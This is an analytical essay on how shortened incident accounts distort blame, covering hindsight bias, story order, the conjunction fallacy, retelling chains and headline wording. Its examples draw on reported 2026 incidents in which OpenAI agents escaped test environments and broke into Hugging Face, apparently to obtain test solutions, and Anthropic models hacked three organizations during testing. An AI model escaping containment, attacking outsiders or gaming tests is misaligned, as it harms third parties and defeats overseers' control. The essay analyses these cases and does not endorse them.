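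Experts who review real accidents show a similar effect. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, collected 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and caused temporary or permanent injury. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists whether the care had been appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

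This result has also lost detail in summary. On its patient-safety site, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality summarises Caplan and colleagues and writes that the anaesthetists were "approximately 30% more likely" to judge the care substandard when the outcome was severe. This could mean a 30% increase, which would raise a share of 40% to 52%, or an increase of 30 percentage points, which would raise it to 70%. The summary also omits the option of calling a case impossible to judge, so its readers cannot tell that some of the lost "appropriate" ratings may have moved to that option instead of to "less than appropriate".

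A single sentence about the outcome is enough to change how people judge a decision. In an experiment reported in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors read short case descriptions and marked the trainees' diagnostic decisions out of ten. The descriptions differed only in the last sentence, which said how the patient did. The average mark was 6.3 when the patient did well and 5.3 when the patient did badly. Marks of five or less meant that the performance was insufficient, so the bad outcome brought the average close to a fail.

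Knowing the outcome may change what people recommend as well as how much they blame. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (*Investigators are human too*, 2025) gave 212 people descriptions of three hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation into the contributing factors, and varied only what happened to the patient. Participants rated the staff's responsibility at 2.99 out of 5 when the patient suffered little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. They also chose 67 punitive recommendations after deaths and 42 after little or no harm. Among the 41 participants with expertise in patient safety, ten chose a punitive recommendation after a death and six after little or no harm.

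These effects are small, and the overall difference in how much the chosen recommendations focused on individuals was not statistically significant. Ratings of how avoidable the incident was did not change with the outcome. The smaller effects might mean that reading an investigation's findings protects people somewhat, but Lea and colleagues gave the findings to everyone, so their experiment cannot show whether it does. The urge to investigate increased more clearly, from 4.09 to 4.73 out of 5, although each version of an incident offered the same lessons.

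### When an outcome is good evidence

Some philosophers doubt that hindsight bias is a bias. *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (Hedden, 2019) describes a juror who hears evidence about a dangerous stretch of railway and has to judge how probable a derailment was. The paper defends the juror who gives a higher figure after learning that a train did derail. The juror has probably not seen everything the railway company knew, and may have misjudged the evidence presented in court. Because a derailment is more likely if the evidence pointed to a high risk than if it pointed to a low one, learning of it should make the juror somewhat more confident that the evidence pointed to a high risk. A juror who did not revise the estimate would be ignoring relevant information.

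*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the argument to people's memories of their own opinions. If people trust their own judgment but are unsure exactly what they used to think, learning that something happened gives them reason to believe that they had half expected it. So even though Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have before learning the outcome, giving that outcome a higher probability was not necessarily irrational. Fischhoff conceded in 1975 that some of the change could reflect learning.

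Whether a revision is justified depends on how uncertain the reader was about the evidence. Suppose that a juror in the drawbridge case thinks there is an 80% chance that the city's evidence supported a flood risk of 5% a year, and a 20% chance that it supported 15%. (These were very popular answers in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment.) Suppose also that floods happen as often as the evidence suggests. Before learning of the flood, the juror's best estimate of the risk is

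0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%,

which is below the 10% that would justify an operator. By Bayes' rule, the flood raises the chance that the evidence supported 15% from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.15) / 0.07 ≈ 43%.

The new estimate is 0.57 × 5% + 0.43 × 15%, or about 9.3%. Raising the estimate from 7% to 9.3% is therefore justified, and at 9.3% the city is still not negligent. If a juror with the same initial beliefs now says 15% and finds the city negligent, that estimate is almost six percentage points too high.

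In general, if m is the reader's average estimate of the risk and v is the variance of the risks that the reader considers possible, the justified estimate after the event is

m + v/m.

The second term is the entire justified revision. It is zero for a reader who knows exactly what risk the evidence supported, and it grows with the reader's uncertainty about that risk. The three readers below all start with an estimate of 7%.

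| What the reader believes the evidence supported | Justified estimate after the flood |
|---|---|
| Certainly 7% | 7% |
| Probably 5% (80%), possibly 15% (20%) | 9.3% |
| Probably 2% (80%), possibly 27% (20%) | 21% |

Fischhoff's students gave the four possible outcomes an average probability of 25% before they knew the ending. By the same formula, a rise of 10.8 points would be justified if their uncertainty about the right figure had a standard deviation of about 16 points, which isn't absurd for people who had read 150 words about an unfamiliar war. The average rise is therefore weak evidence of irrationality, although it is good evidence that knowing an outcome changes how people read the same facts. Because Fischhoff chose the endings without regard to what had really happened, the changes could not have made the students' judgments more accurate overall, however sensible they were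 for someone who believed the ending.

The objection mostly does not apply to Baron and Hershey's experiments. Baron and Hershey agreed that outcomes can be good evidence when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, so they designed cases in which the decision-maker had no such extra knowledge. When the text gives a risk of 8%, or the outcome depends on a roulette wheel, the case belongs in the first row of the table and the reader should not revise the risk at all. People still rated decisions lower when they turned out badly. The anaesthetists' ratings are harder to classify, because a permanent injury could be a sign of poor care that the case notes omitted. A shift of about 30 points seems large for such an inference, but Caplan and colleagues did not measure how much the anaesthetists trusted the notes.

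*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, draws a similar distinction in law. It proposes that courts weigh an outcome by how much more likely it would be under one side's version of the facts than under the other's. If careful and careless operators suffer a rare accident almost equally often, the accident is weak evidence of whether the defendant was careless.

The purpose of the judgment matters too. In their research review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) point out that people are right to use what they learn from an outcome when they plan for the future. The error is to assume that someone should have known it beforehand. After the flood, Duluth might sensibly hire an operator for the next winter even if it had been right not to hire one for the previous one. Similarly, a company can tighten its test environments after an agent escapes without deciding that their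 designers were careless.

### Why shortening should make it worse

The person who shortens an account usually knows the outcome. Fischhoff's relevance ratings suggest that such a writer will keep the facts that seem to explain it. Facts that pointed to a different outcome now look irrelevant, so they are the easiest to cut. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor, as saying that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Before the event, the same signal competes with many others that lead nowhere. A commentary printed with the paper quotes Woods and colleagues, who study human error, as warning that reviewers who know the outcome tend to simplify the situation and miss the dilemmas and uncertainties that people faced.

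A summary of an AI incident typically opens with the harm, for example "AI agents broke into Hugging Face", and then gives a few events that led to it. It rarely has room for the alerts that turned out to be harmless, or for the other options staff considered and their drawbacks. A reader who sees only the warning that came true will naturally wonder how anyone could have missed it.

Shorter accounts can also be more coherent. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is stronger when events form a good story and when the cause is simple. A summary that removes loose ends would probably strengthen the bias for the same reason.

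The Bayesian argument also implies that a short account can distort the judgment of a reader who reasons without any bias, because it leaves the outcome as the best evidence available. Someone who has read the whole record has a fairly good idea of what the evidence supported, like the reader in the second row of the table, while someone who has read only one line has little idea and is closer to the third row. For someone who has read only one line, a rise from 7% to 21% is rational, and so is the verdict of negligence that follows. Baron and Hershey similarly argue that, in the extreme case, a reader who knows only that the outcome was bad can reasonably guess at first that the decision was bad. But the verdict is still wrong if the record shows that the evidence supported only 5%.

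Shortened accounts may also reduce blame. According to Palo Alto University's summary of the German study, hindsight bias results from effortful thinking about causes and disappears when people lack the mental resources for it. Someone who glances at a headline and never tries to explain the event might therefore show less of the bias than someone who studies a report for an hour. Shortening can also remove facts that make a decision look bad, as when OpenAI's August summary left out the June 27 alert. Whether a shorter account increases or reduces blame depends partly on who shortens it and what they want to show.

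Moving the harm from the first sentence of a summary to the last would probably not stop it from influencing readers' judgments. In Fischhoff's passages and in the descriptions of trainee doctors, the outcome came last and still changed people's judgments.

None of these experiments directly tested whether shortening an account makes hindsight or outcome bias worse. Each gave all its participants accounts of about the same length and varied what they knew about the outcome. Comparing the experiments does not help much either. Strohmaier and colleagues used a case of about 400 words and found a smaller hindsight effect than Fischhoff did with 150 words, but their participants were experienced professionals who answered a different kind of question.

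A direct test would need at least four groups. Two would read a full account of an incident, one with the outcome and one without, and two would read a summary in the same two versions. If shortening strengthens the effect of knowing the outcome, the outcome should change the judgments of the summary's readers more than those of the full account's readers. Part of that difference could still be justified, because people who know less about an incident have reason to revise their judgments more when they learn the outcome. To separate justified revision from bias, the researchers would also have to ask the groups without the outcome how sure they were of their estimates, and compare the revision that this uncertainty justifies with the change that the outcome produced.

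## Why does a simple causal story convince more than the evidence warrants?

A short account of an incident usually gives a cause as well as an outcome, and readers may accept the cause only because it makes sense. OpenAI's first explanation of the attack on Hugging Face, that its agents were trying to get test solutions, was convincing for this reason.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, named the general problem the narrative fallacy in *The Black Swan*. In a definition quoted on the LessWrong forum's page *narrative fallacy*, he writes that people struggle to look at a series of facts "without weaving an explanation into them". Explanations make facts easier to remember, but they do harm when they increase "our impression of understanding".

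Researchers can test the claim about harm by giving two groups the same facts, arranging them as a story for one group, and checking whether that group becomes more confident or reaches a different verdict. Taleb's broader attack on journalists and historians is harder to test. In one of his examples, a news service attributed a rise in US government bonds to the capture of Saddam Hussein, and half an hour later attributed a fall to the same capture. An explanation that fits either result doesn't tell us why bonds rose or fell, but one pair of headlines can't show how often journalists make this mistake.

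Taleb also connects stories with compression. A sequence with a pattern takes less space to store than a random one, so anyone who has to shorten a record will look for a pattern. That seems right, but a pattern found this way may still be true.

### The same evidence in a different order

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie tested the effect of story order on mock jurors in an experiment published in 1988. Get Revising's *reaching a verdict persuading a jury 3*, a set of notes for psychology students, reports that 130 university students listened to a recorded trial, gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it. They all heard the same evidence, but each side's evidence came either in story order, which followed the sequence of the original events, or in witness order, which followed the sequence of testimony at the trial.

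| Prosecution's evidence | Defence's evidence | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

Changing only the order moved the share of guilty verdicts by up to 47 percentage points. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 32 students, and the 95% confidence interval for the 47-point gap is roughly 26 to 68 points.

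When both sides used the same order, the two results were only four points apart, which could easily be chance. Story order therefore helped either side, but mainly when the other side didn't have it. This matters for incident summaries, which usually contain only one story.

In later experiments, Pennington and Hastie found that verdicts again depended on how easily people could build a story, even though all the groups remembered the evidence equally well. Better memory for well-ordered evidence therefore probably doesn't explain the students' verdicts. People who gave a judgment after each block of evidence adjusted their opinion step by step, while people who judged only once, at the end, behaved as if they had built a story first. A minister who reads a one-page briefing and then decides is more like the people who judged once.

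Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, proposed that people facing a complicated decision first construct a causal summary of the evidence. Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, explain how jurors do this. Trial evidence arrives out of order and full of gaps. Even jurors who have heard all of it condense it into a story, add motives and events that nobody testified to, and base their verdict on the story "rather than the original 'raw' evidence".

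According to the story model, jurors accept a story if it covers most of the evidence and is coherent. A coherent story has no contradictions, fits what jurors know about the world and has no obvious missing parts. Jurors are more confident in a story if no other coherent story fits the evidence.

These standards are sensible for someone who has seen the whole record, but a reader of a summary can apply them only to the facts that the writer kept. An omitted fact cannot count against the story's coverage or contradict it, and an omitted rival explanation cannot make the story less unique. Shortening can therefore make a story look better by all three standards without making it truer. Investigators who look for a single root cause lose rival explanations in a similar way.

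The explanation in the closing list of Anthropic's July account did not fit most of the runs. Readers could discover this from the whole post, but those who read only the list would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

Hastie and Pennington also used the story model to explain why the jury acquitted Simpson. The prosecution told one linear story, while the defence offered several, including one in which the police planted blood and another in which they contaminated it. This analysis is much weaker evidence for the theory than the mock trials, because it explains a result that was already known, and Hastie and Pennington admit that they had only sketchy information about the jurors.

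### Why added causes seem to make a story likelier

A story can also gain credibility from details that nobody has established. The standard demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983). In 1982, the two psychologists asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood.

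The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because every flood caused by a Californian earthquake is also a flood in North America. In general, for any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

The students gave the flood an average chance of 2.2%, but they gave the earthquake and flood together 3.1%. Rating a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

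People with professional experience also gave two events together a higher chance than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance that both such a break and a Russian invasion of Poland would happen at 0.47%.

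One defence of the forecasters is that someone who had not thought of an invasion might reasonably raise their estimate after reading about one. The first group's mistake would then be a lack of imagination rather than a failure of logic. Another defence is that the first group took the question to mean a break without an invasion. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, rejects the second defence because each group saw only one version of the question and had nothing to compare it with.

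Neither defence works when people see both options side by side. Tversky and Kahneman described a man picked at random from a health survey and asked 115 students which was more probable: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of the students, 58% wrongly chose the second option. When the question was about one man's heart attack and a different man's age, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. Much of the error came from the connection between age and heart attacks, not just from the extra detail.

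Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by probability. One group's list said that he had killed an employee, and the other group's list added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Only 23% of the first group ranked the killing as more likely than drug addiction, compared with 50% of the second. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and is not the first thing that comes to mind.

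A hypothetical incident shows how quickly the probabilities fall. Suppose an AI agent at an online shop cancels 4,000 genuine orders overnight. The log proves this, but nobody knows why it happened, and people at the company suggest causes.

| Claim added to the account | Chance that it is true if the earlier claims are | Chance that the whole account is true |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cancelled the orders | 100% | 100% |
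| It had mistaken them for test orders | 80% | 80% |
| It made that mistake because an engineer had mislabelled them | 70% | 56% |
| The engineer mislabelled them because managers had brought the launch forward | 60% | 34% |

Every claim in the last account is more likely true than false, but the account as a whole is probably wrong. It would still make the best briefing, because each claim answers a question the previous one raised, and the final claim gives the reader somebody to hold responsible.

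The choice of fix depends on how much of the story has to be true for each one to work. If the managers schedule launches later, they are relying on the entire chain, which has a 34% chance of being right. Requiring a person to approve mass cancellations would probably have prevented the incident whichever explanation is correct.

Details lower the probability of an account only when they are additional claims, and can raise it when they are evidence. Suppose investigators find a message in which the engineer complains about labelling orders in a hurry because of the new launch date. If that raises the chance of the last link from 60% to 95% and doesn't change the others, the chance of the full account rises from 34% to 53%. In a summary, "the managers had brought the launch forward, so the engineer was rushing" might rest on such a message or on somebody's guess, and writers who are short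 of space often cut the words that show which.

Tversky and Kahneman also found a way to reduce the error. When they asked for percentages in the heart-attack question, 65% of students gave the combination a higher figure than the heart attack alone. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% did. The share fell to 11% among students who also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. The equivalent for the cancelled orders would be to ask in how many of 100 such incidents all three suggested causes would be right.

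### What happens when people and machines retell a story

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett pioneered the study of retelling in a 1932 book. In his method, serial reproduction, one person reads a story and reproduces it from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and so on. British participants gradually altered a Native American story until it fitted their own culture.

People fill the gaps in what they heard with what they expect, so a message passed through many people drifts towards their expectations. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) compares this process, under certain assumptions, to a statistical method for drawing samples from a probability distribution, in this case the distribution of what people expect others to say. People who retell an AI incident might similarly move it towards the familiar plot of a machine that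 escapes its makers, but none of the experiments described here used an AI incident.

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied how people pass on information about a risk. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. That person then discussed it with a second person, the second discussed it with a third, and so on, for up to ten people in a chain.

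In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next position, and three, all distorted, reached the end. People along the chain also added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end. Negative statements lasted longer than positive ones. In the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, the number of negative statements at the tenth position was about 24% of the number at the first, compared with 11% for positive statements.

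The participants passed on their opinions better than the facts. People who thought chemicals more dangerous tended to pass on a more alarming message, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners' opinions then moved towards the slant of the message, on average by a little under half of the difference. Someone at the end of such a chain can therefore end up with a strong opinion and very little of the evidence behind it. However, the participants were speaking from memory, and a journalist who can consult a written report should lose less of the evidence.

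Language models now do some of this retelling. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through chains of 100 steps. At each step, a fresh copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash had to pass on "the important parts" of what it received. One text was a 195-word invented news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. On average, 8.8 of its 26 tracked details survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain. Hedges such as "likely" had a half-life of one step, so even a short chain would lose many of them.

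Ghafouri and Ferrara then tested human readers. Those who read the original library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly, while those who read a version from the end of a chain answered 42% correctly. The second group also rated the story as less informative. In a separate test with texts on artificial sweeteners, readers found the retold versions more credible than the originals. The credibility of a very cautious text rose from 3.78 to 4.42 on a seven-point scale after retelling. The model made cautious texts more confident and overconfident texts less so.

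Moussaïd and colleagues found that their human chains grew apart. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's message was missing from another's at the start, and 87% was missing by the tenth person. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's AI chains, the texts about sweeteners started with very different levels of certainty and ended with almost the same level. The comparison is rough because one study measured content and the other tone. But readers who see human retellings contradict each other can tell that something has gone wrong, while several AI retellings might agree only because the same model wrote them.

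Results from one model may not apply to others. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) examined how a text's drift depended on the starting text, the instructions and the model. Neither Moussaïd and colleagues nor Ghafouri and Ferrara tested whether causal claims survive better than other facts, so it is still a guess that an incident's story gets simpler and more causal as it spreads.

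### When a coherent story deserves belief

Rejecting every neat explanation would also be a mistake. Anyone who has to prevent the next incident needs a view about what caused the last one, and a bare list of events doesn't show what to change. Tversky and Kahneman suggest judging an uncertain message by how informative it would be if true, weighted by the chance that it is true. "Something went wrong with the agent" is almost certainly true but useless. The mislabelling explanation in the invented example has only a 56% chance of being right, but the company can use it to decide where to look.

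Coherence is often good evidence too. A false explanation usually conflicts with something in the record, so an explanation that fits many separate facts has passed many tests. How strong this evidence is depends on where the facts came from.

Suppose a suspected cause has a 30% chance of being right before anyone looks at the evidence. Each piece of evidence has an 80% chance of pointing to this cause if it is the true one, and 20% if it is not. A piece that points to the cause therefore multiplies the odds by four, and a piece that points away divides them by four. A summary includes three pieces of evidence, all of which point to the cause.

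| Where the three pieces came from | Chance that the cause is right |
|---|---|
| They are independent, and they are all the evidence there is | 96% |
| They all repeat a single original source | 63% |
| They are independent, but the writer left out three others that pointed away | 30% |

The summary could be word for word the same in all three cases. In the first, its coherence is strong evidence for the explanation. In the last, the full record leaves the explanation's probability at its starting value of 30%, and the summary is coherent only because of what the writer left out. A reader who mistakes the last case for the first will be about 96% sure of the explanation. Restoring everything to the summary would not necessarily help, since irrelevant detail can also harm judgment. The reader mainly needs to know whether the pieces of evidence are independent and whether any evidence counts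 against the explanation.

Sometimes a mistaken story fits all the known facts. An experiment can still expose it, as Anthropic's restarts of the Mythos 5 run did.

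## How does the wording of a short account shift blame and fixes?

Mock jurors reached different verdicts when only the order of the evidence changed. Word choice can have a similar effect. A headline has room for one or two subjects, so its writer has to decide who appears to have done what.

### One crash, three news stories

In the closest experiment to this question, Goddard, Ralph, Thigpen and colleagues had 999 people each read one of three news stories about an invented crash in which a driver killed a 46-year-old man (*Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, 2019). BikePGH, a cycling group in Pittsburgh, includes all three stories in its tip sheet for journalists, *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023).

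The first story followed common newspaper style. Its headline was "Pedestrian struck and killed on east side", and it described an "accident" in which a car struck a man "wearing dark clothing". The second had the headline "Driver hits, kills pedestrian on east side", called the event a crash and left out the clothing. The third kept the driver as the subject but also described similar deaths. It reported that eight pedestrians had died in the city that year, 20% more than by the same date a year earlier. Three of them had died on this stretch of road, which had fast traffic and lacked streetlights.

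Making the driver the subject reduced blame on the pedestrian by 30%, according to BikePGH. It also increased blame on the driver, according to Nira's *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020), a press release from Goddard's university. Readers of the third story shifted blame from the pedestrian to features of the road, according to Hannigan (2021), a news item in *Research* from the university of two other team members.

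Naming the driver changed whom people blamed, but support for changes to infrastructure rose only when the story added facts about the road and the other deaths. Gizmodo reports that 85.3% of people who read the first story supported such changes, as did 85.2% of those who read the second and 93.4% of those who read the third. If the groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the eight-point rise is roughly 3 to 13 points. An editor who rewrites a headline about an AI incident to name the company might likewise change whom readers blame without changing which fix they prefer.

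The first two stories differed in more than grammar, so the experiment can't separate the effect of naming the driver from the effects of the other changes, as Posavec (2023) points out in *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, a Croatian master's thesis on language and blame. The dark clothing, for example, suggests the victim was hard to see. A writer might cut that detail just to save space and still change whom readers blame.

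*Language Matters* (von Schneidemesser and Caviola, 2025) repeated the experiment with 1,537 people in Germany. Its third story mentioned other deaths, the lack of a pedestrian crossing and police measurements showing that drivers often broke the speed limit there.

| Readers' answers | Usual newspaper style | Driver as subject | Driver as subject, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's share of responsibility | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
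| Driver's share | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Share of other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Would take away the driver's licence | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Support a safe-walking campaign | 52.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% |
| Support more police checks | 65.4% | 67.7% | 70.9% |
| Support redesigning the street | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

Changing the wording affected blame less than it had in the American experiment, and adding context again had a larger effect than the wording. The context increased blame for the driver, perhaps because readers concluded that this driver was speeding too. The third story also left out a sentence, included in the other two, saying that the driver had overlooked the pedestrian. Setting an incident among similar ones can therefore increase blame for an individual as well as interest in the wider system.

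In von Schneidemesser and Caviola's German study, context significantly raised support for police checks and lowered support for the campaign to teach pedestrians to cross safely. The rise in support for redesigning the street was not statistically significant. They nevertheless write in the abstract that context "increased support for structural interventions". A city official who read only the abstract would probably overestimate how much a news story can increase support for street redesign.

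None of the stories established who was at fault, so the experiments show that wording and context shift blame, but not which version assigns it correctly. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola acknowledge that "Driver hits pedestrian" would be just as accurate if the pedestrian had been walking illegally on a motorway.

### Who toppled the candle?

To isolate the effect of grammar, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students one of two accounts of the same accident, in which a Mrs Smith starts a fire in a restaurant. One group read an agentive version, which makes a person the subject of the damaging act: "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth". The other group read a non-agentive version, in which "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited".

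Students who read the agentive version blamed Mrs Smith more, rating her blame at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 in the other group. On average, they also thought she should pay more of the $1,500 damage, $935 compared with $689.

In a second experiment, 179 students also learned how much blame an independent panel had assigned to Mrs Smith. The agentive version still added $153 to her bill. Raising the panel's rating from its lowest to its highest level added about $549, so changing the grammar of six verbs had more than a quarter of that effect.

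The wording affected blame even when people had seen the event. Fausey and Boroditsky asked 589 people about the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Almost everyone had heard of the incident, and about two-thirds watched a six-second clip of it during the experiment. People who read that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" gave him 39% of the blame on average, compared with 30% among people who read that part of the bodice tore. Watching the clip did not significantly change this gap. A slanted summary of an AI incident may still influence an official who then looks at the logs, although logs contain far more evidence than a six-second clip.

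Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated both restaurant experiments. They found effects of about the original size among American adults. Among Croatian students, the effect on blame was less than half as large, and grammar made no significant difference to the money owed.

Posavec then wrote 13 new stories about accidents, again in Croatian, and tested them on 462 people. The grammar significantly changed blame in four of the stories and punishment in none. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce fewer than one significant result on average across 13 stories, so the effect on blame is probably real but depends on the story. In English, the effect is well supported for one restaurant fire and one Super Bowl show, but it is less certain that it extends to a data breach.

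Posavec describes a warning by Vesel (2020) about US Forest Service guidance on reporting the causes of forest fires. The Forest Service told writers to be concise and to use active verbs for causes. Vesel argued that this combination makes readers more likely to blame the people involved and overlook their circumstances. Active verbs make reports clearer, but they can also lead a writer to name a culprit before there is enough evidence to identify one.

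### "Escaped" or "left connected"?

Journalists faced similar choices on July 30, 2026, when Anthropic published its first account of its incidents. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests.

The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) ended with "on their own". An Associated Press story by Chan (2026), *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, left out the escape. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* in an editor's note, explaining that a misunderstanding had left the test environment connected to the internet and that the models did not "escape".

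| Wording | Who or what acts | Fix that it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News: AI models "escaped test and hacked 3 organizations on their own" | The models | Stronger barriers around tests and tighter control of models |
| Chan: "AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing" | The models | Training models not to attack outsiders, or limits on such tests |
| Axios' correction: a misunderstanding "left the models' evaluation environment connected to the internet" | A misunderstanding | Clearer agreements with contractors and a check of the connection before each test |
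| Invented for comparison: "Anthropic and partner left AI test online, and models hacked 3 organizations" | Two companies, then the models | Checks on how companies run tests, as well as better training |

The last column is an inference from the experiments on crashes and accidents. No experiment on these headlines is known.

"Escaped" is the most misleading word in the table because it implies that the models overcame a barrier. A reader who believes this will probably want a stronger barrier, but it was more urgent to check that the existing one was in place. The word was accurate for the OpenAI incident, disclosed nine days earlier. ABC News also used it in its headline for that story and may have carried it over.

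The word "escaped" also brings to mind a captive or an animal. *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) tested the effect of a similar image by describing crime in an invented city as either a beast or a virus. Enforcement was suggested by 74% of participants who read the beast version and 56% of those who read the virus version, and only 3% said the metaphor had influenced them. However, Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in four follow-up experiments published in 2014, so this is weak evidence that "escaped" makes readers favor containment.

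"On their own" is correct if it means that nobody directed the attacks step by step, but it can also suggest, misleadingly, that the models had goals of their own. Anthropic reported no evidence of a model pursuing any goal except the one its test had set. ABC News included that finding and quoted Anthropic's explanation of the misunderstanding. Chan's article never mentions the misunderstanding, so someone who read both articles to the end would learn more about the cause from ABC's, even though its headline is more misleading.

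The Axios correction fixed a factual error, but its wording is also slanted. Its subject is a misunderstanding instead of the two companies, which can check network connections and sign contracts. Like "the candle toppled", this wording probably directs less blame at the companies than naming them would. Anthropic's own account used a similar construction, saying that "internet access was available" because of a misunderstanding. A reader who saw only this explanation would also miss the faults in the models that Anthropic acknowledged in September.

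The invented headline mentions both the set-up and the models' actions. It has 12 words, two fewer than the ABC News headline, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission. Such a headline would probably have been harder to write on the first day, when journalists had only Anthropic's account of how the two companies had misunderstood each other.

The closest experiment on AI gives little reason to expect a large effect. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), Petersen and Almor analysed answers from 122 students who read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose medical advice put several people in hospital and killed one. One version said the chatbot "made an error" and "recommended" a dangerous cure. The other said the company created the chatbot and a recommendation "was generated" by it.

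Petersen and Almor concluded that the agentive version made readers hold the company less responsible, and made those with little experience of AI hold the chatbot more responsible. These results come from a statistical model that took experience into account. The plain averages differed little between versions. On a 100-point scale, the chatbot's responsibility averaged 49.9 in the agentive version and 49.1 in the other. The company's average was slightly higher in the agentive version, at 72.1 compared with 69.3, which is the opposite of the reported effect. A larger experiment with real headlines could settle the matter by asking readers to divide blame among Anthropic, Irregular and the models, and then to choose a fix.

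### The nearest human

A short account can also put too much blame on a person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator of a complex automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

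One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little training for. They made serious mistakes, but "pilot error" leaves out how the automation put them in that position. Safety drivers in self-driving test cars have a similarly limited role, as in Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe.

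AI agents often work without an operator, so the nearest humans may be contractors or staff on call. If a summary of the OpenAI incident mentioned only one human decision, it might be the on-call staff's response to the June 27 alert, which could easily look like the cause of the attack. The summary might leave out the people who designed the tests, whose decisions came earlier and are harder to describe in a sentence.

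Blame can also shift from people to the machine. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe the worry that blaming an AI system shields the engineers, executives and institutions whose decisions shaped it. They cite a Tom's Hardware report of a claim that an AI coding tool had caused outages at Amazon's cloud business. Amazon called both incidents user error. In a short account, "AI blunder" and "user error" each leave out the people who decided what the tool could do without approval.

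Experiments suggest that whether people blame the human or the machine depends on which one made a mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about invented crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both did, participants blamed the machine less, as Elish's idea would predict.

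Petersen and Almor's students gave average responsibility ratings of about 71 to the company, 49 to the chatbot, and 42 to the patients who followed the advice. This doesn't necessarily contradict the moral crumple zone, because the story included no doctor or employee who could have absorbed the blame. The story also mentioned a lawsuit against the company, which may have prompted students to blame it. In both experiments, the researchers chose which people and mistakes readers would hear about, as the writer of a summary does.

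Killoran and Park argue that blaming an AI system can be useful even though the system cannot be morally responsible. In an opinion article rather than an experiment, they propose that institutions read public blame as a sign of what went wrong. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Ignorance:** people blame a system because they can't understand it, which points to a lack of transparency.
- **Diminished control:** people complain that a system overruled them or left them unable to intervene, which points to a need for human oversight.
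- **Condemnation:** people think a system crossed a moral line, which points to a need to review the rules for its use.

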